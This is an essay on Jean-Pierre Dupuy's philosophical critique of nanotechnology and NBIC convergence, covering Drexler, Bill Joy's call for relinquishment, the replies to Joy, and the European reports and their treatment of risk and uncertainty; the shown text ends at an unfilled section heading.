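# Jean-Pierre Dupuy's critique of nanotechnology and converging technologies, and its extension to AI

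## What was the plan to merge nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science?

An American research plan for "NBIC convergence" proposed developing nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (the study of how minds perceive, reason and remember) together, so that each would speed up the others. Public argument about the plan mostly concerned its risks, but the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who criticised it in the early 2000s, was concerned with what the engineers would be trying to do. In an article for the *Annales des Mines*, a French engineering journal, Dupuy (2004) wrote that the engineers of the coming technologies would deliberately aim for *non-maîtrise*, or non-mastery, whereas critics of technology usually suppose that engineers want mastery over nature and sometimes lose it through carelessness. These engineers would build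 complex structures, explore what the structures could do, and measure success largely by how much their creations surprised them. He thought artificial life, genetic algorithms, robotics and distributed artificial intelligence already worked this way.

### Two pictures of nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of the nanometre, a billionth of a metre. A chain of five to ten atoms is about one nanometre long and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres thick, according to the European Commission's *Nanotechnologies* (2004), which came out of an expert workshop in Brussels. Quantum effects begin to matter at this size, so a material can show properties that larger pieces of it lack. By 2004 shops already sold cosmetics, clothing and sports goods that used such materials. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research in the United States, expected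 a market of $700 billion by 2008.

Histories of nanotechnology often begin with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave in 1959. Feynman saw nothing in the laws of physics against moving matter atom by atom. He imagined a chemist writing down a substance and a physicist making it by putting the atoms where the chemist said. Dupuy and Alexei Grinbaum, his colleague at the École Polytechnique, doubted that this explained much. They pointed out in *Living with Uncertainty* (2005) that chemists had been manipulating matter at the atomic scale for two centuries, so if nanotechnology were only that, it would call for no new philosophy.

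Around 2000, the word "nanotechnology" covered two rather different things. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, calls the first "essentially a branch of materials science". Its early products were stain-resistant cloth and antibacterial food containers, and better water filters and lighter armour were expected to follow. The second came from the American engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described working machines the size of large molecules.

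Drexler drew his idea for a molecular machine from the living cell. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads genetic instructions and links small molecules in the order they specify. To Drexler, this looked like a programmable machine tool. His "assembler" would do the same job with tougher and far more varied materials, holding reactive molecules in position and bonding them one after another. Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet (2007) write in *Nanomachine* that Drexler treats molecules as rigid blocks, like the pieces of a construction set, and molecular manufacture as today's automated factory shrunk to the smallest scale. A "replicator" combines several assemblers with a tape of instructions and a device to read it, which in theory lets it build a copy of itself.

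The machines' ability to copy themselves made the second picture famous and frightening. In the "grey goo" scenario, a programming accident makes them multiply without limit, and they destroy part or all of the biosphere by using up its carbon as raw material. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) brought the idea to a mass audience.

Drexler argued over whether an assembler could exist with Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, the cage-shaped molecules of carbon. Smalley argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be made of atoms, and so would be too thick to work inside a chemical reaction and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler answered that he had proposed no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules without them. In Dupuy's summary, Smalley also accused Drexler of irresponsibly spreading fear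 of threats that would never arrive, and Drexler accused Smalley of irresponsibly keeping society from preparing for dangers that might. Dupuy thought Drexler had won politically, regardless of who was right about the science, because in November 2003 the US Congress passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a study of self-replicating nanorobots.

The sober and wild pictures of nanotechnology were less separate than researchers later claimed. In 2002 the physicist Michel Lannoo, who headed the physical and mathematical sciences at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, said that Drexler's work had influenced him greatly and that he had bought twenty-five copies of *Engines of Creation* for his laboratory to read. Dupuy complained that two years later, promoters of nanotechnology in France thought it proper to laugh at Drexler. He called this a double language, in which scientists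 present the grandest prospects to funders, then describe their work as modest and ordinary when asked about the dangers.

### The American report of 2002

Dupuy thought that nothing offered grander prospects than *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 report sponsored by the NSF and the US Department of Commerce. It grew out of a workshop the two bodies held in December 2001. Its editors were Mihail Roco, who coordinated the federal nanotechnology programme, and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist on the NSF's staff. They wrote an overview and followed it with many separate statements by scientists, managers, politicians and futurists, so the report contains both conventional proposals in medicine and farming and speculation about moving a mind into a computer.

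*Converging Technologies* (Nordmann, 2004), the European reply to the American report, explains how some of the four fields help one another. Because everything material consists of atoms and molecules, nanotechnology offers a common framework for all hardware, and it also gives biologists finer probes and sensors. Biotechnology offers nanotechnology the cell's own mechanisms for recognising molecules and carrying them to a target. Information technology supplies the computing power to model both. The role of cognitive science is less obvious, but anyone who wants to connect a device to a brain needs to know what the brain is doing.

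On this basis, the overview and the statements promised that fast direct links between brains and machines would change factory work, driving, warfare and sport, and that people would control the genetics of humans, animals and crops. One contributor imagined a new sense that would let a reader "gulp" a whole book, making its contents immediately available for reasoning. The editors set some of their goals only ten to twenty years away. The more distant prospects included inexhaustible energy, an end to language barriers, and world peace, and humanity might come to resemble a single brain whose parts were spread through society. According to the volume, wholly new ethical principles might also govern matters such as brain implants, while older customs would survive in some areas of life, though it was hard to predict which.

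Bainbridge's role drew particular attention in France. In *Les transhumains s’emparent des nanotechs*, published in a newsletter that monitors genetically modified crops, Noisette (2004) reported that Bainbridge had studied religious sects before the NSF recruited him in 1999 and was an associate editor of the main journal of transhumanism. Transhumanists want people to use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the species. Dupuy went further, writing that Bainbridge campaigned for a "cyber-humanity" that would reach immortality by transferring the contents of the brain to computer memory. According to Dupuy, Bainbridge expected the churches and other established institutions to resist, and had called for rebellion and the founding of secret societies.

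Both accounts come from opponents. Roco spoke more cautiously than his co-editor, and Noisette quotes him as denying any wish to alter human integrity or control brains. Bainbridge's beliefs are also weak evidence of what NSF-funded laboratories were doing from day to day. But he was not alone in his interest in human enhancement, since the sponsors had put it in the report's title.

### The European answer of 2004

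The European Commission set up its own group of twenty-five experts in December 2003. The historian Kristine Bruland chaired it, and the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann was rapporteur, the member who drafts the text. Dupuy was also a member, as was Françoise Roure, a senior official at the French economics ministry. According to Coenen, Rader and Fleischer's *Of Visions, Dreams and Nightmares*, the group delivered its report in July 2004, and a conference in Brussels that September opened the public discussion.

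Nordmann and his colleagues left the goal open. They defined converging technologies as those that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal", which made better human performance one goal among many. A Norwegian researcher had given them the example of converging technologies for salmon-productive waters, a programme that would combine bioinformatics, salmon genomics, economics and other fields, but not nanotechnology. The group called its own approach "Converging Technologies for the European Knowledge Society". It preferred engineering *for* the mind and body, such as better tools for handling information or monitoring one's own health, to engineering *of* them, such as rewiring the brain. Its sixteen recommendations included a strict separation between European research and military ambitions, and a permanent observatory to follow the research as it happened.

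Nordmann (2007), in *Knots and Strands*, later summarized the contrast as two creeds. The American one was "We need technological innovation to realize human potential", and the European one was "We need social innovation to realize technological potential." He added that each side mistook its regional outlook for a universal one, and that he had done so himself on Europe's behalf. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, people came to see the European report as the official EU approach. The two reports differed less than these creeds suggest, because the Europeans also wanted convergence and asked the Commission to fund it for the sake of economic competitiveness.

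Nordmann wrote in the European report that engineers can apparently get something truly new out of self-organization only if they relax their control and do not know the new properties beforehand, and that unknown properties may bring unknown dangers. To the extent that researchers "really set out to produce unpredictabilities", then, somebody must monitor and constrain their work. The report left open how far researchers do this. The group wanted philosophers of science to find out how much engineers draw on theories of complexity and self-organization, and whether those theories help create novelty. Dupuy, a member of the group, had already asserted five months earlier that engineers set out to produce unpredictability.

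### Five terms

The argument depends on a handful of words that writers on nanotechnology often run together.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assembly | Parts join into an ordered structure without anyone placing them one by one | Carbon nanotubes take up their positions along a strand of DNA |
| Self-organization | Order arises from the interactions of a system's parts, with no outside plan for the whole | Starlings form a flock that no bird directs |
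| Self-replication | A system makes copies of itself | A bacterium divides in two |
| Top-down design | The engineer starts from a wanted function and devises a structure to perform it | A clockmaker cuts gears so that the hands keep time |
| Bottom-up design, in Dupuy's sense | The engineer starts from a complex structure and explores what it can do | A programmer sets simple digital organisms loose and watches what they become |

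In November 2003, scientists in Israel built transistors by using DNA as a scaffold for nanotubes. Dupuy and Grinbaum cite this work as a sign that engineers were harnessing life's capacity for self-organization. But the team got the transistors it wanted. Because parts can assemble themselves into exactly what the designer intended, self-assembly alone does not amount to non-mastery.

"Bottom-up" is even easier to misread, because nanotechnologists used it to mean building a thing out of atoms and molecules rather than carving it from a larger block. Drexler's assemblers are bottom-up in that sense but top-down in Dupuy's, because the designer decides beforehand what the product will be and what each part is for.

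### Dupuy and his texts

Dupuy came to philosophy from engineering. He studied at the École Polytechnique, became a state mining engineer, and sat on the Conseil général des Mines, a body of senior engineers that advised the French government on industry and technology. In *Et l'Ouphipo fut*, a short autobiographical questionnaire, Dupuy (2009) recalled that only skill with equations had counted at Polytechnique, which he said was why he never became a physicist. He credited Ivan Illich, the critic of industrial society, and René Girard, who wrote on violence and the sacred, with turning him to philosophy. In 1982 he founded a research centre at Polytechnique, the Centre de recherche en épistémologie appliquée (CREA), which he directed until 1999. He also taught at Stanford.

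Dupuy knew the science of self-organisation firsthand. He had organised a conference on it at Cerisy, in Normandy, in the 1980s, and another at Stanford on order and disorder. In an essay for Metanexus, he recalled that the Chilean scientist Francisco Varela, co-founder of the theory of autopoietic systems (systems that continually produce themselves), came to work at his centre after being driven out of Chile. Dupuy considered Varela an intellectual peer, so he was writing about a tradition he admired and had helped to build in France.

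Dupuy's main texts on the subject appeared within a few years of each other and overlap a good deal. For instance, the passage on engineers who lose control on purpose appears in French in early 2004 and again, reworked, in the English article with Grinbaum.

- 2000: *The Mechanization of the Mind*, a history of cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines that took shape in the 1940s. Dupuy later drew on it to trace NBIC convergence to a 1948 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann.
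- 2002: *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, on "enlightened doomsaying", his doctrine that people should treat a catastrophe as certain in order to prevent it.
- February 2004: the article in the *Annales des Mines*, which cites the warning that the computer scientist Bill Joy had published four years before.
- March 2004: "Complexity and Uncertainty", a paper for the European Commission's workshop on the risks of nanotechnology, which he was unable to attend.
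- Late 2004: a report to the French government with Roure, and the essay by Dupuy (2004), in *Les rêves de la raison*.
- 2004 or 2005: *Living with Uncertainty*, in which Dupuy and Grinbaum proposed an "ongoing normative assessment" of nanotechnology, a continuous public judgement of it while it develops. The journal's PDF bears the date winter 2004, and its web page spring 2005.
- 2006: a further article on the ethics of the field, by Dupuy (2006), in *Les défis éthiques des nanotechnologies*.

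## What did Bill Joy warn of, and where did Dupuy part from him?

When Dupuy asked in 2004 why technology had become so dangerous, he accepted that it was dangerous on the authority of two scientists, the American computer engineer Bill Joy and the British Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees. Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. In his Wired magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might drive humanity to extinction, and that people should give up the most dangerous work in all three.

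### Joy's argument

Joy dated his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. It included a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, predicting that people would come to depend on machines so completely that switching them off "would amount to suicide". Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought him criminally insane but could not dismiss the passage.

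Joy's argument starts from self-replication. A bomb explodes once, whereas "one bot can become many". Joy had worked for 25 years on computer networks, where runaway copying at worst disables a machine or takes down a service. An engineered germ or a molecular machine that copied itself would do its damage in the physical world.

Joy warned that a small group or even one person could use the new technologies to cause mass destruction, because they would need only knowledge. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". A nuclear weapon, by contrast, required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes usually required large facilities. His example for genetic engineering was *The White Plague*, a novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a disease he has made. Joy remarked that we are lucky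 Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist. He also pointed out that governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, while competing companies were developing the new technologies for profit. These companies, Joy said, had nothing to gain from publicising the dangers.

Joy thought there was little time. He had stopped worrying about nanotechnology in the early 1990s, after physicists persuaded him that it might never work, but in 1999 a colleague told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. He now expected the breakthrough to Drexler's assemblers within twenty years, and computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030. (The twenty years ran out in 2020 without an assembler.)

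Joy considered two other ways to avoid the danger and rejected both. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the danger might well follow the colonists. Drexler had proposed a shield of defensive nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thought nothing could stop it from attacking the biosphere itself. That left relinquishment, his term for limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

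Joy's precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned into a general ban. The United States had concluded that such weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so inventing them would only arm its enemies. The precedent is weaker than Joy suggests, since the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly kept a large weapons programme. Joy admitted that verification would be harder this time. Inspectors would have to look inside ordinary companies and computer networks, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would need something like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report violations. He never listed the research he wanted stopped.

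### The replies

John Seely Brown, who directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, disputed Joy's assumption that what a technology could do was what would happen. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, compared him with the forecasters of the 1950s who promised a nuclear power plant in every home. Those forecasters had not accounted for protesters, regulators, treaties and the neighbours of Three Mile Island, which together greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had met similar resistance within about a year. Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds, and companies that had looked unstoppable were trying to placate boycotting consumers.

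A year later Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, argued that anything that copies itself needs suitable surroundings, so people can control it by controlling those surroundings, as they have long done with sanitation and health codes. Even the tropical seaweed that escaped from aquariums and spread along the coast of France needed a niche without predators, and they argued that artificial replicators would be much more delicate. They quoted Ralph Merkle, who had designed molecular machines with Drexler, as saying that such systems work only in carefully controlled artificial environments. Brown and Duguid still saw value in Joy's warning. They hoped it would prove "self-unfulfilling" by alarming people enough to build the institutions that would prevent the disaster. But they thought his remedy, which they understood to be principled scientists refusing dangerous work,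 was feeble next to the threat he described.

Brown and Duguid's examples suit some of Joy's fears better than others. The public can stop a seed company, which has to sell its seeds, or a power company, which has to build its reactor where people can see it, but someone who wants to release a plague needs no customers. Brown and Duguid replied that laboratories watch one another closely and that a loner could hardly threaten society as a whole, but Joy had denied the second point, and they gave little evidence for it. Their reassurance about robots has also aged badly. In 2000 they thought computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with a five-year-old's command of language, but computers now converse fluently and write working software.

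Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted nearly all of Joy's claims about the danger and said he often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he thought that defence could work and that no single field could be picked out and given up. He saw nanotechnology as the result of miniaturisation in every industry, pursued through many projects with different goals. A ban, he argued, would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. Kurzweil instead proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would agree not to build anything able to replicate in a natural environment. Replicators would also have to get their instructions from a secure central computer, so that they could not copy themselves without permission. He would add regulation, surveillance by law enforcement and specific technical defences.

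Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. He estimated that viruses did damage worth less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people got from computers and networks. Computer viruses are rarely lethal, but Kurzweil thought this helped his case, because people would respond far more vigorously to something that killed. They might, but defences against computer viruses improved through repeated failure, and a society may not survive many failures against a lethal replicator. Kurzweil also conceded that the central-computer safeguard is impossible for living organisms, so it would not protect against a plague, the danger of genetic engineering that worried Joy most.

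The philosopher Max More thought relinquishment politically absurd. His reply, the transhumanist Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), focused on Joy's hope that people might "agree, as a species" about where they were going. More argued that six billion people would not agree to forgo technologies that promised medicine, wealth and military power. They had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. If only the responsible countries held back, they would leave themselves vulnerable to irresponsible ones, so More wanted open societies to move faster.

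More also questioned whether survival should outweigh everything else. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which believing in God takes little sacrifice and may save you from eternal loss. Relinquishment is an equally easy bet only if it also takes little sacrifice, and More thought it would do enormous harm, because billions of people would go on dying of diseases that the abandoned research might have cured. He would not have thought relinquishment clearly right even if it improved the odds of survival. Joy can answer part of More's criticism, since he had written that without agreement an arms race was likely, and was perhaps the greatest risk of all, but he had no plan for getting that agreement.

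### What Dupuy took from Joy

Dupuy mentions Joy in one footnote of the article in the *Annales des Mines*. He calls him one of America's most brilliant computer scientists, quotes the essay's subtitle about humans becoming "an endangered species", and also cites Rees's book *Our Final Hour* (2003). He uses the two men only to show that some leading scientists now see "technoscience", science and technology fused into one activity, as the main threat to human survival. He does not go through Joy's reasoning about replication or mention the replies to it, and is interested instead in how things came to this.

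Dupuy says some philosophers argue that Descartes's dream of mastering nature has gone wrong, and that people must now learn to master their own mastery. He says of them, "Ils n'ont rien compris" (they have understood nothing). He thinks the engineer of the future will be a sorcerer's apprentice on purpose, deliberately starting processes that no one can control.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Dupuy and Grinbaum likewise write that people will lose command of their creations "neither by error nor by terror" but by design. The subtitle of Rees's book includes the words "Terror, Error, and Environmental Disaster", so the phrase is probably a reply to Rees. It works equally well as a reply to Joy, since the dangers he described were accidents and deliberate abuse.

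Joy thought scientists in the "rapture of discovery" failed to see what their inventions would do, and he quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson on the "technical arrogance" of those who had built nuclear weapons. He also knew that complex systems are hard to predict, because a change in one part cascades through the others. But Joy had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable and saw these surprises as failures, while Dupuy describes engineers who would be disappointed if their creations didn't surprise them.

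Much of Joy's case depends on machines that might never exist, and Dupuy noticed how easily a sceptic could dismiss runaway nanomachines by denying that anyone could build them. Dupuy's own claim has the advantage of not depending on such machines. He and Grinbaum write that engineers can set off processes they do not control just by working with complex systems that organise themselves, without any of Drexler's self-assemblers.

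Because Dupuy's argument doesn't depend on self-replication, it also doesn't explain how the technology would threaten human survival. In Joy's account, people die because something copies itself and spreads, and nobody can stop it. Dupuy's engineers mainly give up specifying and predicting what their creations will do, but an unpredictable creation can still be easy to switch off. A computer simulation of a flock of birds, for example, may do things its programmer never expected without threatening anyone. To show that such creations could cause human extinction, Dupuy needs a further reason why people couldn't stop them, and replication is the obvious candidate. He repeats Joy's alarming conclusion in a footnote without the mechanism that supports it.

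Dupuy did not return to Joy in *Les rêves de la raison* or in his 2006 essay on the ethics of nanotechnology. He was still alarmed, and he directed that alarm at the people promoting the field. According to the journal's summary, *Quand les technologies convergeront* (Dupuy, 2004) described them as powerful, potentially highly dangerous and driven by "a demiurgic plan to manufacture life", and called them a grave threat that demanded urgent action.

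### Why Dupuy rejected a moratorium

The urgent action Dupuy wanted did not include stopping the research. In the *Annales des Mines* he calls it naive to imagine a moratorium, or even, in the short term, legal regulation. He argues that either would have to be worldwide and would be easily defeated by the forces at work, which are scientists excited by the prospect of breakthroughs, companies attracted by huge markets, and governments terrified of losing an industrial and military race. He does not name Joy here, and a moratorium, which can be temporary, is milder than relinquishment. In his footnotes he mentions a moratorium that the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, had proposed at a conference in Johannesburg and that was "obviously" not adopted.

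Dupuy gave a second reason in *Les rêves de la raison*, the preface to a book on precaution. One of the book's contributors had argued that under international law and world trade rules, almost the only way to oppose a new technology is to show scientifically that it endangers something everybody values, mainly health or the environment. Dupuy concluded that nobody could impose a moratorium on research on the grounds that it changed our picture of the human person or our relation to nature, the effects he thought mattered most.

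On the politics, Dupuy agrees with More, a transhumanist, that the world will not stop developing the technology. More concludes that the open societies should hurry, while Dupuy thinks the best one can hope for is that impact studies and permanent monitoring by people from many disciplines will keep pace with the technology and, where possible, get ahead of it. Dupuy and Roure's report to the French government, *Les nanotechnologies* (2004), also treated the field's development as inevitable and gave priority to coordination between ministries and to international dialogue.

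This remedy looks weaker, although the diagnosis is graver. Better safety practice would reduce accidents, but if engineers want to be surprised, an impact study done in advance has little to work with, because neither they nor the assessors know what the creation will do. Monitoring would reveal the surprise after it happened, but someone would then need the power to intervene, and Dupuy says the law would be swept aside.

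Dupuy may have given up on the law too quickly. He spends only two sentences asserting that regulation is weak, and he notes in his footnote on ETC's failed moratorium that the same group had once made Monsanto back down over genetically modified crops. Campaigners had beaten at least one of the forces he thought irresistible, although in a market where shoppers could refuse the product. Kurzweil's narrower kind of relinquishment also deserved his attention. Inspectors could check for breaches of a rule against building things that replicate in the wild, whereas it is hard to see how anyone would write a rule against wanting to be surprised.

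Dupuy's better answer is that people can be talked out of an aim, but not out of an accident. He wanted scientists to study the history and philosophy of science, reflect on their work as part of their training, and share responsibility with the public. In *Les rêves de la raison* he wrote that there would be no way out of the crisis without a principle of self-limitation. His approach is close to Joy's oath for scientists, but does not include Joy's inspectors. It is slow, and it does nothing about the companies and governments that Dupuy himself counted among the driving forces.

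Dupuy came nearest to relinquishment in his 2006 essay, which ends with a thirteenth-century Jewish tale he had heard from the biophysicist Henri Atlan. The prophet Jeremiah makes an artificial man, a golem, which warns him that nobody will now be able to tell God's creatures from his. Jeremiah unmakes the golem at its suggestion. He concludes that people should keep seeking the knowledge that would let them create a man, but should not create one. Joy wanted limits on the knowledge itself, so Dupuy's version asks researchers to give up less. But it depends on the distinction between knowing and making, and Dupuy had argued two years earlier that NBIC convergence would erase that distinction. Even in the tale, Jeremiah could be sure of his knowledge only because he had made the golem.

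## What did Dupuy's reports advise, and why did he reject risk analysis?

Dupuy had ruled out a moratorium, so he had to tell governments what to do instead, and in 2004 he had two chances. The first was a workshop that the European Commission's health and consumer protection department planned for 1 and 2 March, on the dangers nanotechnology might pose within three to five years. The department asked the invited experts to send short position statements beforehand. Dupuy wrote "Complexity and Uncertainty" in response, but a legal notice says the views are the author's own.

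Most of the other experts sent a few pages on subjects such as the toxicity of fine particles, insurance or military security. Dupuy sent more than twenty, largely on complexity and the philosophy of time, and much of the text reappeared almost unchanged in his article with Grinbaum. His contribution had little influence on the workshop's conclusions. The twelve recommendations that the European Commission published include a naming system for nanoparticles, registry numbers, better instruments and a review of existing regulations. They also call for institutions to monitor the field and for a dialogue with the public, which Dupuy also wanted, as did many people with no interest in his philosophy.

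### The report with Roure

The second opportunity was the French report, dated 15 November 2004. The request came from inside the administration. Two councils of senior state engineers, one for mining and industry and one for information technology, had a joint section on innovation and enterprise, which put the study on its work programme to prepare for an evaluation of French policy.

Dupuy's co-author, Roure, did not share all his concerns. Roure (2004) wrote that mastery (*la maîtrise*) of nanotechnologies over the next twenty years would be one of the keys to competitiveness for half a century. Her article appeared in the same issue of the *Annales des Mines* in which Dupuy wrote that engineers were aiming at non-mastery. Their joint report contains both outlooks, often on neighbouring pages.

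Dupuy and Roure found that governments around the world had spent 3.5 billion euros on nanotechnology in 2003, including 180 million by France, and that this spending was growing by 40 per cent a year. They distrusted the market forecasts because the NSF had predicted a market of a trillion dollars a year before 2015 without publishing its method. Experts agreed that nobody could yet predict the properties of manufactured nanoparticles, so no assessment of their dangers to health could be complete. European calls for research proposals already required a section on ethics, but nobody had prepared the applicants, the evaluators or the people who wrote the calls for it.

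The introduction calls the technology's development inevitable on the grounds that only nanotechnologies will be able to get round the immense difficulties of climate, ageing, pollution and energy. Dupuy put his name to this argument even though, nine months earlier, he had listed the same kind of thinking among the forces promoting the field. He had described a headlong rush in which only technology seems able to contain the harm that technology does.

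The authors considered two of the thirteen recommendations most urgent, both administrative: permanent coordination between ministries, and a single body answerable for carrying out the policy. Several others were conventional support for an industry, such as backing French work on technical standards and creating a research network for the converging technologies. The safety recommendations included having regional inspectors watch every site that handled nanoparticles and having the national institutes for health and safety at work start classifying products. The national ethics committee was to get the means to follow the subject, and the large research organisations were to set up programmes on its ethical and social implications. One recommendation supported the European observatory of converging technologies that the Commission's expert group had proposed.

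The report is also more favorable to regulation than Dupuy had been in February, when he called even short-term regulation naive. He and Roure wrote that a voluntary code of conduct would be useful but insufficient, and that it would eventually need precise rules and inspection alongside it. In the meantime, they wanted existing chemical and biosafety rules adapted to very small particles. These proposals give the state more to do than accompany the technology with studies. Dupuy may have changed his mind, or Roure may have prevailed.

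The report's known effects, as its authors describe them, are modest and unrelated to non-mastery. France included their idea of an observatory in its official position for a meeting of EU ministers on 24 September 2004, before the report was finished. They also pressed for Europe and the United States to share the secretariat of a new international standards committee, and a European standards group adopted that position in early October.

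### The double language

Dupuy thought that scientists had made an honest public discussion almost impossible by using a double language, grand for funders and modest for critics. In his examples from biology, they tell funders that the genome contains the essence of a living being, that genetically modified crops will end hunger for good, and that nanobiotechnology will cure cancer and AIDS. They tell critics that DNA is only a molecule and isn't even alive, that people have practised genetic engineering since the Neolithic, and that nanobiotechnology is just science carrying on as usual.

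Dupuy's first piece of French evidence is Lannoo's admiration for Drexler, whom French promoters of nanotechnology were ridiculing by 2004. The second is a research ministry brochure on the "nanoworld", which promised immense benefits for health and the environment and said that the risks could to some extent be controlled. It also said that the risks of self-reproducing systems must not be hidden, so the ministry was taking seriously a danger that the promoters mocked. The third is NanoToLife, a group of European research centres whose name was short for "Bringing Nanotechnology to Life". The phrase could mean bringing nanotechnology into existence or bringing it closer to the life sciences, but Dupuy thought it also expressed an ambition to manufacture life.

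These examples don't quite prove the charge. Double language requires the same people to say one thing to funders and another to critics, but Dupuy shows one physicist praising Drexler and other, unnamed people ridiculing him. He attaches no names to the pairs from biology either. The ministry printed the promise and the danger side by side, which is closer to candour, and the name NanoToLife is mainly a pun. Laurent and Petit (2005), in *Nanosciences and its Convergence with other Technologies*, also pointed out that pioneers such as Drexler and Joy had often raised the alarm themselves before the public was paying attention, which they called a strange case of the sorcerer's apprentice playing Cassandra.

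Dupuy was more convincing about the consequences. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists secured the right to regulate genetic engineering themselves. Thirty years later, he wrote, the public saw even the smallest achievement of biotechnology as monstrous. The promoters of nanotechnology feared the same reaction and turned to "communication" and "acceptability", advertising words that he found indecent coming from scientists. His own report with Roure is not entirely free of such language. It recommends improving the image of nanotechnologies in secondary schools, and suggests that countries might one day gain a competitive advantage by anticipating what society will tolerate.

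### What counts as a risk

Even a candid argument about risks would not have satisfied Dupuy, because he thought that most of what mattered about the new technologies was not a risk. He set three conditions for something to count as a risk. There must be a possible harm, which everyone counts as negative. The harm must have some degree of likelihood. And there must be a population that might suffer it, whose "utilities" (in economics, how far each person's preferences are satisfied) measure how bad it would be.

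A chemical plant that might leak meets all three. Nobody wants the leak, engineers can estimate how often such plants fail, and the people living nearby can be counted. An analyst can multiply the likelihood of a leak by the total loss it would cause and compare the result with the plant's benefits.

Dupuy then applied the conditions to the NSF's prediction that nanotechnology would transform civilization. He thought nobody could say whether the transformation would be good or bad, how likely it was, or how to add up its gains and losses in utility over the whole population. He doesn't explain why the utilities can't be added up, but one reason is that a different civilization would change what people want. Someone who grew up with a brain implant might welcome a change that their grandparents dreaded, and the calculation has no rule for choosing between their preferences.

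A risk analyst could reply that the example is unfair because "transformation of civilization" is a slogan, which no method can evaluate. If it were broken down into effects such as lost jobs, infected implants or patents concentrated in a few companies, much of it would meet the conditions. Dupuy answers that the technologies are converging, so their effects form a system, and assessing the "new risks" one by one is a trap. The warning is reasonable, but he never traces such a system of effects for an actual product, which would have shown what the piecemeal analysis misses.

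Dupuy did not want to abolish risk analysis. He and Roure called toxicology absolutely necessary, and they borrowed the phrase "tyranny of risk analysis" from Britain's Environment Agency to describe what happens when nothing else counts. He used the research ministry's brochure as an example of this too, because it raised "questions of ethics" and then immediately proposed to weigh risks against advantages, as if that answered them. Dupuy said any Kantian would object to this confusion of ethics with prudence.

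He lost this argument in practice. According to *Les politiques des nanotechnologies*, a French book on the politics of the field, a 2004 report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering framed all later debates in terms of opportunities and risks. Risk analysis had trouble even with nanoparticles, where it should work best. Strand and Kjølberg (2011), in *Regulating Nanoparticles*, found that Europe's strategy of filling gaps in existing rules dealt poorly with uncertainty and ignorance.

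### Uncertainty that research cannot remove

Decision theorists have a standard way to meet Dupuy's second condition when nobody knows how likely a harm is. Since the statistician Leonard Savage's work in the 1950s, they have allowed a probability to express a person's degree of belief. An analyst without figures can therefore start from an informed guess and revise it as evidence comes in. This approach treats all uncertainty as epistemic, meaning that it comes from the limits of someone's knowledge. Dupuy thought the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against grave harm, made the same assumption. His reason was that the principle refers to the current state of knowledge, which implies that research could improve it.

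Dupuy held that the obstacle was ontological, meaning that it lay in the things themselves. In the paper for the European Commission, he called it "objective" and gave two reasons. The first is that complex systems have tipping points. A food web or a network of chemical reactions can absorb shocks for a long time, then suddenly collapse or turn into something else, and the warning signs come too late. Comparing costs and benefits produces nothing of interest while the system is far from the threshold, and becomes meaningless near it.

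His second reason is that some processes have no description shorter than themselves, so the only way to find out what they will do is to let them run. Dupuy concluded that even perfect knowledge of how such a process started would not be enough to predict it.

That conclusion goes too far. If the process follows fixed rules, someone who knew its exact starting point and had a faster computer could run a copy and see the result first. Without a shortcut, prediction takes a lot of computation, but it is still possible. Engineers can also run a contained system a thousand times and count the failures, which gives them the kind of frequency that Dupuy says is missing. He writes that in most cases we do not know where the tipping points are, which seems to be a gap in knowledge that research might narrow.

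His case is stronger for events that can happen only once. Nobody can rerun human society to see how often it survives convergence, so Dupuy and Grinbaum say that each great future discovery or catastrophe must be treated as a singular event. A follower of Savage would still assign it a probability. Dupuy and Grinbaum reply that real people don't invent probabilities without any experience to go on, and are more likely to be paralysed. This may well be true, but it is a claim about psychology and doesn't show that the uncertainty is in the world.

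These objections do not refute their further observation that learning more sometimes reveals complications nobody suspected, which can leave a government less sure what to do. An official who promises that another five years of study will settle the matter may therefore be promising the impossible.

### Effects on power

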